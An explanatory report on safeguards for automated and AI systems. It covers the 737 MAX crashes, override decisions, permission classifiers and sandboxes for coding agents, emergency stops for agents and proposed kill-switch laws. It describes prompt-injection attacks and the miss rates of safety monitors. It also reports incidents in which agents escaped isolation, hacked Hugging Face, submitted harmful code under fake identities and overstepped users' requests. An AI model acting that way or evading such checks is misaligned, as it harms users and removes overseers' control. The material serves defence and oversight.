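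After the first crash, Boeing and the US regulator reminded crews of the cut-out procedure. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew followed it, but by then the aircraft was fast and badly out of balance. The air pressed so hard on the tail that they could not turn the wheel by hand. They apparently reconnected the motor to move the tail. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

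On the 737 MAX, either of the two off switches disconnected both the automatic commands and the pilots' electric control. On older 737s, one of the switches disconnected only the automatic commands. A switch that stopped MCAS alone would have let the crew keep using the motor they needed.

Boeing's redesign also addresses the cause. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. This check follows the first priority of Auto GCAS, under which a system does nothing when its measurements may be wrong. MCAS also acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column.

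### Whether to provide an off switch

The MAX crews needed a way to disconnect the automation, but an unconscious F-16 pilot needs a safeguard that works without any decision from the pilot. If a safeguard has a switch, people may turn it off for convenience, or because they are under pressure and mistake a correct action for a fault. A safeguard without a switch avoids these errors, but its designers must be sure that it will never do serious harm by itself. Few designers can be sure of that, especially when the safeguard takes over the controls.

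Whether operators can disable a safeguard while the AI controller is running should depend on what happens when the safeguard is wrong. If a pressure trip shuts off the steam for no reason, the plant loses production but the vessel is still safe, so the operator doesn't need to disable the trip while the controller runs. The designer can make the bypass switch work only when the controller is off, and leave exceptions to the bypass procedure.

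A safeguard that steers, flies or gives medicine can hurt someone if it acts when it shouldn't, so it should have a switch that a person can reach at once. The switch should disconnect only the safeguard and, where possible, only while the person holds it down. The designer should test whether people can find the switch and use it correctly amid the alarms that a fault would set off. If the safeguard is on an AI agent, the agent must not be able to operate the switch.

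### Telling a faulty safeguard from an unwelcome one

Before overriding a safeguard, an operator has to judge whether it is broken or is working correctly but blocking the task. No single sign is conclusive, but some are much better evidence than others.

| Signs of a faulty safeguard | Signs of an unwelcome one |
|---|---|
| An independent instrument contradicts its reading | Independent instruments agree with it, or nobody has looked |
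| Its action brings the hazard closer | Its action reduces the hazard but costs time or money |
| It keeps acting after the system has reached a safe state | It stops once the system is back within its limits |
| It reports something physically impossible, such as high pressure in an open, empty vessel | It reports something unlikely but possible |
| It began to misbehave after a repair or a sensor fault | It has become a nuisance because production is behind schedule |

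The independent instrument must not share a sensor with the AI controller or the safeguard. If the only evidence against the trip is that the controller reads a normal pressure, the operator can't tell whether the controller or the safeguard is right. The same applies when an AI agent explains convincingly why a filter was wrong to block its command, because the explanation may rest on the mistake that the filter caught.

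A past record of spurious trips is weaker evidence than it seems. Overriding is reasonable only if the harm expected from obeying the safeguard exceeds the harm expected from ignoring it. Let p be the probability that the safeguard is right, H the harm if people ignore a correct activation and C the cost of obeying a wrong one. The operator should override only if

p < C ÷ (C + H)

If a burst vessel costs €10 million and an unnecessary shutdown costs €20,000, obeying a trip is worthwhile when the chance that it is real exceeds about 0.2%. In the first section's invented example, 24 of the safeguard's 25 trips were spurious, which leaves a 4% chance that the next one is real. Because 4% is well above the threshold, the operator should still obey the next trip, and then have the safeguard repaired.

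The 737 MAX was at the other extreme. Obeying a false MCAS command would destroy the aircraft, so C was as large as H and the threshold was about 50%. Once the instruments disagreed and the nose kept dropping, the crews had ample reason to override. Operators can seldom do this calculation during an emergency, so the designer has to do it beforehand and write down which signs justify an override and what to do next.

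When the signs conflict about whether the safeguard is faulty and the system has a safe state, the operator can stop the primary system before touching the safeguard. If the safeguard was faulty, the company has lost some production. The operator also has to log any override, with the alarms and readings that led to it, so that the next crew doesn't start work with the same broken sensor.

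## Checking an AI agent's actions before they run

A coding agent writes and changes software by issuing its own commands, often hundreds in a day. Most are harmless, such as running a test, but a few could delete a database or publish a password. The agent's user can have a person or a second AI model check the commands, confine the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, or let everything run unchecked. Most of the published evidence on these choices concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and much of it comes from Anthropic itself.

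### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What happens to a command | What the protection depends on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The agent waits for a yes or no | Someone reading and understanding every request | The person approves a harmful command out of habit |
| A classifier decides | A second AI model allows or blocks it | The model recognising harm from the information it receives | The model misjudges the command or never receives it |
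| A sandbox limits what the agent can reach | It runs, but only in a closed-off area | Well-chosen limits, and software that enforces them | The agent damages something inside the area |
| Nothing checks | It runs at once | The agent's own judgement | Every mistake takes effect |

Only the sandbox protects without anyone judging the command. A sandbox that blocked access to the hosting company's servers would have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, whatever the agent had misunderstood. But a sandbox can't distinguish good changes from bad ones inside the project folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

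Developers often put security rules, such as "never commit secrets", in a file that the agent reads. These rules work only if the agent follows them, so they are part of the primary system and cannot replace a check on its actions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that Claude Code's built-in permission controls could enforce at most about 17% of such rules, and a human-labelled sample suggests the share is lower.

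### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier post. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a careful user would approve 99% of the prompts if 99% of the commands were harmless.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that people bypass these checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a general-purpose program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. It is unclear whether these two percentages are of all users or only of those with a rule. The share of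 users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Permission checks were off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the work as a whole, and a user who dislikes it can ask for a different one. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "trivial monitoring", where a person can only stop a process, from "involved interaction", where a person shapes it repeatedly. It argues that involved interaction gives people more opportunity to notice problems. Permission prompts are close to trivial monitoring. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% shows that they pay attention to plans, not that they would catch a dangerous one.

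People can do better when the requests are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who decided on every action, each described in plain words, blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

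For a second group, a model allowed eight of the actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants approved 46% of those seven. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them, and the group blocked only about 40% overall. Some approvals may have been sensible, since most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, a model that detects every doubtful action gives limited protection if people then approve those actions.

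### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic compared people with its classifier in a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

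Anthropic reports that the testers blocked 143 of the commands and the classifier 937. The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

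As a fallback safeguard, the testers had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.86. The classifier's PFD was 0.11, close to the 0.1 that analysts usually assume for an operator's response to an alarm. The testers also got worse as they answered more prompts, which is broadly consistent with the cry-wolf effect. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

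If a command needed approval from both a human reviewer and the classifier, 110 commands that should have been blocked (10.4%) would still get through. The reviewer alone would miss 86% and the classifier alone 11.0%, so adding a reviewer to the classifier would prevent few misses, and someone would have to answer every prompt.

If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses (13.6%), but they caught only six. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 such trials, which suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands, as different language models often do. But that calculation treats all 1,053 cases as separate evidence, and Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If most of the misses came from three or four commands, the six catches are weak evidence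 about any others. Even if the 116 misses were unrelated, the true share that people would catch could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

The trial may also misjudge how developers behave at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and could not recognise the name of an important database. A developer who knows the project might catch more dangerous commands, or fewer after approving thousands of harmless prompts. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which probably helped the classifier. Anthropic gives no figure for harmless commands that the classifier blocked in the trial. Because the vendor planted the commands, the trial can't show whether the classifier shares the agent's misunderstandings.

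Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. The classifier may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic advises people to review commands themselves when changing live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work in which serious harm was possible.

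### What the classifier receives

Anthropic calls the arrangement with the classifier auto mode. Actions that only read files, and some routine work that is easy to review and reverse, go ahead without the classifier. It judges everything else in two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. A command that passes the filter runs immediately.
2. If the filter flags the command, the model examines the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

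The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes, because the agent could otherwise persuade the classifier with a plausible excuse, such as that the user had already given permission. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier actions, such as files and web pages, because these may contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

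Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the results, it performed worse on cases where the agent had gone too far. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the combination Anthropic chose, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

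After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the decision. Most false blocks therefore lead to just one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decisions to the user, or ends the session if nobody is present. This limit is important because each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss a dangerous action. With a miss rate of 17% and independent errors, an agent that made three dangerous attempts would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance is probably lower, since a classifier that blocks one attempt is likely to block a similar one.

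### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the complete system, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5%. However, the second stage also increased the number of misses. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the complete system missed 17%.

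A rate based on 52 cases, about nine of them misses, is very uncertain. Its standard error is

√(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.052

Two standard errors either way give a range of about 7% to 27%, and a method better suited to small samples gives 9% to 30%. Neither range accounts for how Anthropic found the cases, which came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing. But real agents produced these cases, so they are better evidence about shared misunderstandings than planted commands are.

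In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having approved it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not approved overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

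*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test focused on this weakness. The researchers wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose exact scope was not, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared cluster where similar jobs belonged to other people. Each request had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (20%).

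More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier because auto mode treats actions of their type as routine. Of the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% without checks.

| Test | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases and 10,000 ordinary actions (Anthropic, March 2026) | 17% | 0.4% |
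| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside (Anthropic, March 2026) | 5.7% | |
| 1,053 planted commands (Anthropic, August 2026) | 11% | |
| Ambiguous requests, actions that reached the classifier (Ji and colleagues) | 70% | 32% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | 20% |

The 17% and 81% figures can both be right. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which an agent seldom encounters in everyday use. To tell them apart, the classifier would often need to know who owns which job, but Anthropic doesn't show it the results that contain this information. Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap to a difference in workload. They tested one model on invented tasks in April 2026, so their figure doesn't estimate the miss rate in normal use, but it does show how much that rate can rise when instructions are vague. They didn't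 give people the same prompts, so the test can't show whether a human reviewer would have done better.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since then. It now receives some facts about the project, such as whether code is about to go to a public or private destination, and users can list actions that it must never approve. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases before and after a round of improvements. According to Anthropic, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On cases that Anthropic had never received, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before.

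### Checking the effects as well as the command

Sometimes nobody could judge a command from its text. A command to clear out temporary files may do just that in one project and delete the source code in another, depending on a script that it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a safeguard called Caper for such cases. It works in four steps:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's sandbox.
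2. It runs the command there with the network off, and records what changes.
3. A separate model receives a short report of the effects and compares them with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the copy and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which the requested command also did hidden damage. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, so an approver that reads only the text can't tell them apart. One checking model blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and also blocked 8.8% of the harmless twins. Its miss rate of 91.2% and false-block rate of 8.8% add up to 100%, the limit that Wan and colleagues proved for a monitor that has no information to tell two situations apart. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked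 1.0% of the harmless twins.

Within Claude Code, 62.7% of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced it. On SABER, a set of 682 tasks by other researchers, the rates were 14.8% and 10.0%. Wu and colleagues ran both safeguards with models from other companies, so the results compare the two designs but don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. They also created the 102 tasks to expose the weakness that Caper addresses, so the smaller difference on SABER is probably a better guide to what other users would gain.

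Wu and colleagues also tried showing the agent what its command had changed and leaving it to undo any damage. Even then, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. This supports having something other than the agent decide whether to keep the changes, before they become permanent.

Caper took about three seconds per decision, roughly as long as the same approver without the report. But it can only undo changes inside the sandbox. If a task needs the network, someone has to redirect or simulate the connection during the trial run, because nobody can take back a password once it has been sent. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs.

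### A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a sandbox with an automatic reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent has to ask before it crosses the sandbox boundary, and a separate AI agent can answer in place of the user. OpenAI says it separates the two roles because an agent optimised to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

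This arrangement requires far fewer decisions. Ji and colleagues cite a similar effect in Claude Code, where Anthropic's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The arrangement's weakness is that the reviewer examines only requests to leave the area. Wu and colleagues note that most of the harm in their tests happened inside the workspace, where Codex's reviewer would not have looked under its default settings.

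In synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went too far, according to the company's own figures, reported by Claw Times. That is close to the 89% from Anthropic's trial, but the two companies used different cases, so the figures don't show which product is better. In one internal OpenAI sample, the reviewer rejected seven of 720 requests that would otherwise have interrupted a person. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the rejections and stopped for the user after the other three.

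The only direct comparison is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 scenarios containing hostile text meant to redirect the agent, with ten attempts at each. In Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on, so the reviewer seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. The Claude result is therefore good evidence about the models' own resistance to these attacks but very little evidence about how well auto mode's classifier works.

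### Whether people leave the check on

A classifier interrupts people less than prompts do, which removes one of the main motives for switching checks off. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions. At Gusto, a software company, prompts had been pushing engineers towards turning off permission checks altogether. After the change to auto mode, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions there. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes, but the developers who adopted it first may have been more productive anyway, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

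The bypass formula from an earlier section shows that switching off a check matters more when the check works well. Suppose 25% of dangerous commands arise in sessions with checks off. If people do the checking in the other sessions and miss 86% of dangerous commands, the effective PFD is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.86, or about 0.90. The bypass makes little difference in this case because people catch so few dangerous commands anyway. If the classifier does the checking, the effective PFD is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.11, or about 0.33, three times the classifier's own 0.11. Most of the remaining risk would then come from the bypass, so persuading people to leave the classifier on would reduce risk much more than improving it further.

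On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. By 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Auto mode suspends users' broadest allow-rules, which would let commands skip the classifier. Users can still turn the checks off, and Anthropic's announcement came too early to show whether fewer of them now do so.

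Anthropic still recommends that people review commands themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who switches out of auto mode for that work and verifies each action by hand. His sessions usually last about 20 minutes, which should keep the prompts few enough to read.

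## Stopping an AI system and carrying on without it

Checks on single commands always miss a few harmful ones, so the owner of an AI agent also needs a way to stop the agent altogether. This can be hard. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (America First Policy Institute, 2026) points out that the autonomy and tool use that make agents useful also make them hard to control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

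After an AI system stops, somebody has to do its work or decide that the work can wait. The fallback is usually people who have not done the job by hand for some time.

### What continues after the program closes

Suppose the purchasing agent from the earlier sections orders parts the factory doesn't need because of a false instruction hidden in a supplier's quotation. The maintenance planner notices at two in the morning and closes the program. That copy of the agent can't do anything more, but its earlier actions still have effects.

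| What the agent did before the stop | What happens afterwards | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled five orders for 6 a.m. | The payment service sends them | Cancelling them at the payment service |
| Started a second agent on a cloud server | The second agent keeps buying | Shutting it down and revoking its login |
| Emailed a supplier a new delivery address | The supplier ships the parts there | Phoning the supplier |
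| Created an access token for a supplier's website | Any program that holds the token can still place orders | Cancelling the token at the supplier |
| Raised a minimum stock level in the database | The ordinary stock program reorders parts every week | Restoring the old number |

In the last case no AI is involved any more. A conventional program is correctly following a number that the agent changed.

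Something similar nearly happened in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, 10 of the 122 runs included actions on the real internet that nobody had authorised. In one of them, an agent offered harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected the code. If the maintainer had accepted it, shutting down the agent would not have removed the code.

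Telling the agent to stop is weaker still, because it relies on the agent to obey and shut itself down. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that a stop instruction is worth little if the agent can still use its tools.

### An emergency stop in seven steps

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, pending formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the model. The steps below arrange that advice into a workable sequence.

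**1. Operators have to decide who may order the stop** before the agent starts work. Earlier NCSC guidance, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, also recommends that teams settle in advance who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it. Who should be able to stop it isn't obvious when the agent is part of purchased software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have the authority.

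It makes sense to let many people stop an agent but only a few restart it. The earlier rule for overriding a safeguard also applies to stopping an agent. If an unnecessary stop costs €2,000 and a runaway purchasing agent could waste €100,000, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a real problem exceeds 2,000 ÷ 102,000, or about 2%. If a planner has to wake a director first, that will take more time than the decision justifies.

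Some developers want to remove people from this step. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. According to a blog post by Goryachev (2026), OpenAI's process in September sent automated alerts to staff, who had 30 minutes to verify them. An agent that kept running and issued a command every ten seconds would issue 180 more in that time. It would be safer to pause the agent automatically when the alert arrives and use the 30 minutes to decide whether it may continue.

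**2. Identify the agent and its copies.** The team needs a list of its agents and any helper agents they may start, with the owner, machine and permissions of each. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike launched a product that stops an agent, keeps it from restarting and cuts off its network access. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objected in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Mitiga sells help with detection, but the objection is sound. If the team can't find all the copies within a few minutes, it should cut off network access immediately and search for them afterwards.

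**3. Revoke the credentials.** The NCSC counts API keys, permissions granted through other services and sessions that are still logged in toward the damage an agent can do. Closing an agent's account may not end all of this access. Some access tokens work until they expire because the system receiving them checks only the token, not whether the account still exists. An agent could therefore keep working for up to a day with tokens that last a day, but for no more than five minutes with five-minute tokens.

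Each agent also needs its own identity. If the purchasing agent works under the planner's login, revoking that login to stop the agent also locks out the planner, who now has to cancel the agent's orders.

**4. Cutting off the network and the model.** An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Cutting off the model leaves the harness running. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, University of Florida law professor Thinh Nguyen points out that the harness can then switch to another company's model. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops. That may be true if the harness could be anywhere, but a factory that runs its agent on one known server can unplug that server. It can also block all of the server's connections except the few the job requires,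 which the NCSC recommends doing from the start.

**5. Find the instructions already sent.** The agent's account is the easiest record to read but the least reliable. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an article by a co-founder of Mitiga, recommends using the logs of the systems that received the instructions, because the agent doesn't write those. For the purchasing agent, these are the records of the payment service, the mail server, the database and the suppliers. The team should start with the instructions that will take effect soonest, here the five orders due at 6 a.m.

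**6. The team checks that the activity has ended.** A green light on a dashboard shows only that the program received the stop command. Better evidence would be that the payment service has refused the agent's old login and that no new orders have appeared. The team has to keep watching for longer than the agent could schedule ahead, so if it could place orders a week in advance, they need to watch for more than a week.

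The AI Security Institute discovered its problem through unusual data transfers, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This is encouraging, though the institute knew exactly where its agents were running.

**7. Repairing what the agent did.** Some of this is technical, such as restoring a database, but much of it is telling other people about the error so they can protect themselves. According to the same TechRadar article, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* mentions the simple precaution of making an agent's outside activity easy to trace to its owner, so that a stranger who notices something wrong knows whom to call.

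The team should copy the logs and the state of the machine before wiping anything, or it may never find out what to repair.

A sudden stop can do damage too. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, cutting its power can leave some records in both databases and some in neither. The designer can reduce this risk by making the agent work in small units that either finish or change nothing. The stop can then wait a few seconds for the current unit to finish, unless that unit is causing the harm.

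### Practising the stop

All seven steps can look complete on paper and still fail when they are needed. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for internet providers in which a test agent makes several harmless simulated changes. Halfway through, while an account update and a message to a vendor are still pending, someone withdraws the agent's permission. An independent check then establishes whether the queued changes stopped, the credentials no longer work and any delegated tasks ended.

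Homeland Security Newswire adds that agents that work together should be drilled together. A stop that works on a single agent may fail in a group of ten if another agent's task list includes restarting the stopped one. Whoever runs the factory's purchasing agent could do this drill in an afternoon with a dummy supplier. Both articles present the drill as a sensible idea and report no results.

### What the law requires

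Most of the proposed laws would apply to the developer of a model rather than the organisation that uses it. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain technically able to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

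Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* sets out the terms of the bill, which would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing, at cloud prices, to develop and are run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct by an AI caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might begin by disabling one capability. The company would carry out the order because the government would have no switch of its own. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the fines at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

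The bill had stalled by 20 September, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that an attempt to rush a separate AI Emergency Button Act through the Senate failed on 16 September, and that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. Each bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027, when its term ends.

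California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that gave officials and experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order doesn't require companies to install a kill switch, and that in 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* adds that the experts must consider whether an independent party should keep verifying that such a switch works. This is the most useful part of the proposal, because an untested shutdown has an unknown probability of failure on demand (PFD).

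The British government rejected an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones that would have added a kill switch to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports the government's reasoning that Britain can't simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. In October the government said it would consider strengthening the bill against AI systems that evade human oversight, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

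The European Union has adopted rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, but they are not yet in force. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to override its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires these systems to cope with errors and faults, and names backup or fail-safe plans as one way to do this.

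Both articles were to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. That law took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even once the articles apply, a company could meet Article 14 with a working stop button and still have nobody able to do the system's work after it is stopped.

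### For and against a mandatory switch

Supporters argue that a developer has to build the ability to shut down a model before anyone needs it, because nobody can improvise it during an emergency and a company racing its competitors may put it off. In a press release quoted by Reason, Lieu argued that the government also needs clear authority and a process. Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that a switch would set a minimum that every leading developer has to meet, though it would not make AI secure by itself.

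Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, fears that companies would do only the minimum. He also doubts that the government could use the law quickly enough to end a cyberattack, and expects it to misuse the power or cause unforeseen problems.

There are also practical objections to kill switches. Large models run on many machines in many places, many applications depend on each model, and a harness can switch to another supplier. In the TechRadar article against kill switches, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the year's incidents, which came from bad configuration and weak monitoring. The executive recommends being able to revoke one agent's access without affecting anything else.

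That last argument is right about prevention, but a stop is meant to limit harm after prevention has failed. Revoking one system's access is also a kind of off switch, and it's the better one for a company with a single misbehaving agent. It doesn't help when the model itself is causing problems at thousands of companies, because only the developer can deal with that.

The case for requiring developers to maintain and test a graduated shutdown therefore seems strong, but the case for letting a government department order one is weaker, because a mistaken order could do very great harm. Neither measure would affect models that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

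A shutdown by the developer would also be a common-cause failure for its customers. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows could break down overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. To limit the disruption, the American bill would let the government require a developer to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. But an earlier version may have the same fault, and then every customer would have to fall back on its own staff at once.

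### Why people lose track of an automated process

A person who takes over from an AI system needs *situation awareness*, which Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who takes over a distillation column may see at once that the liquid level is at 60%, but need longer to work out that it is rising because the weather has changed and will trigger an alarm in ten minutes. The AI had been adjusting for such changes, so the operator had no reason to follow them.

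Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an automated adviser, which then failed. Participants who had left every decision to the adviser took longer to decide for themselves than those who had been working by hand. They had noticed the basic facts about as well, but understood less of what those facts meant. Partial automation caused smaller problems, which supports having operators make some of the decisions even when the AI could make them all.

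Better displays can help with this loss, because it lasts only until the person has caught up. Skills that have faded from lack of use take much longer to recover.

### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Hand-flying and instrument scanning held up fairly well, even among pilots who seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

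If the same is true in other jobs, a yearly session in which operators turn valves by hand would practise the skill they are least likely to lose. They also need to practise working out what has gone wrong.

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a system at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor had the AI's help. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

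| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

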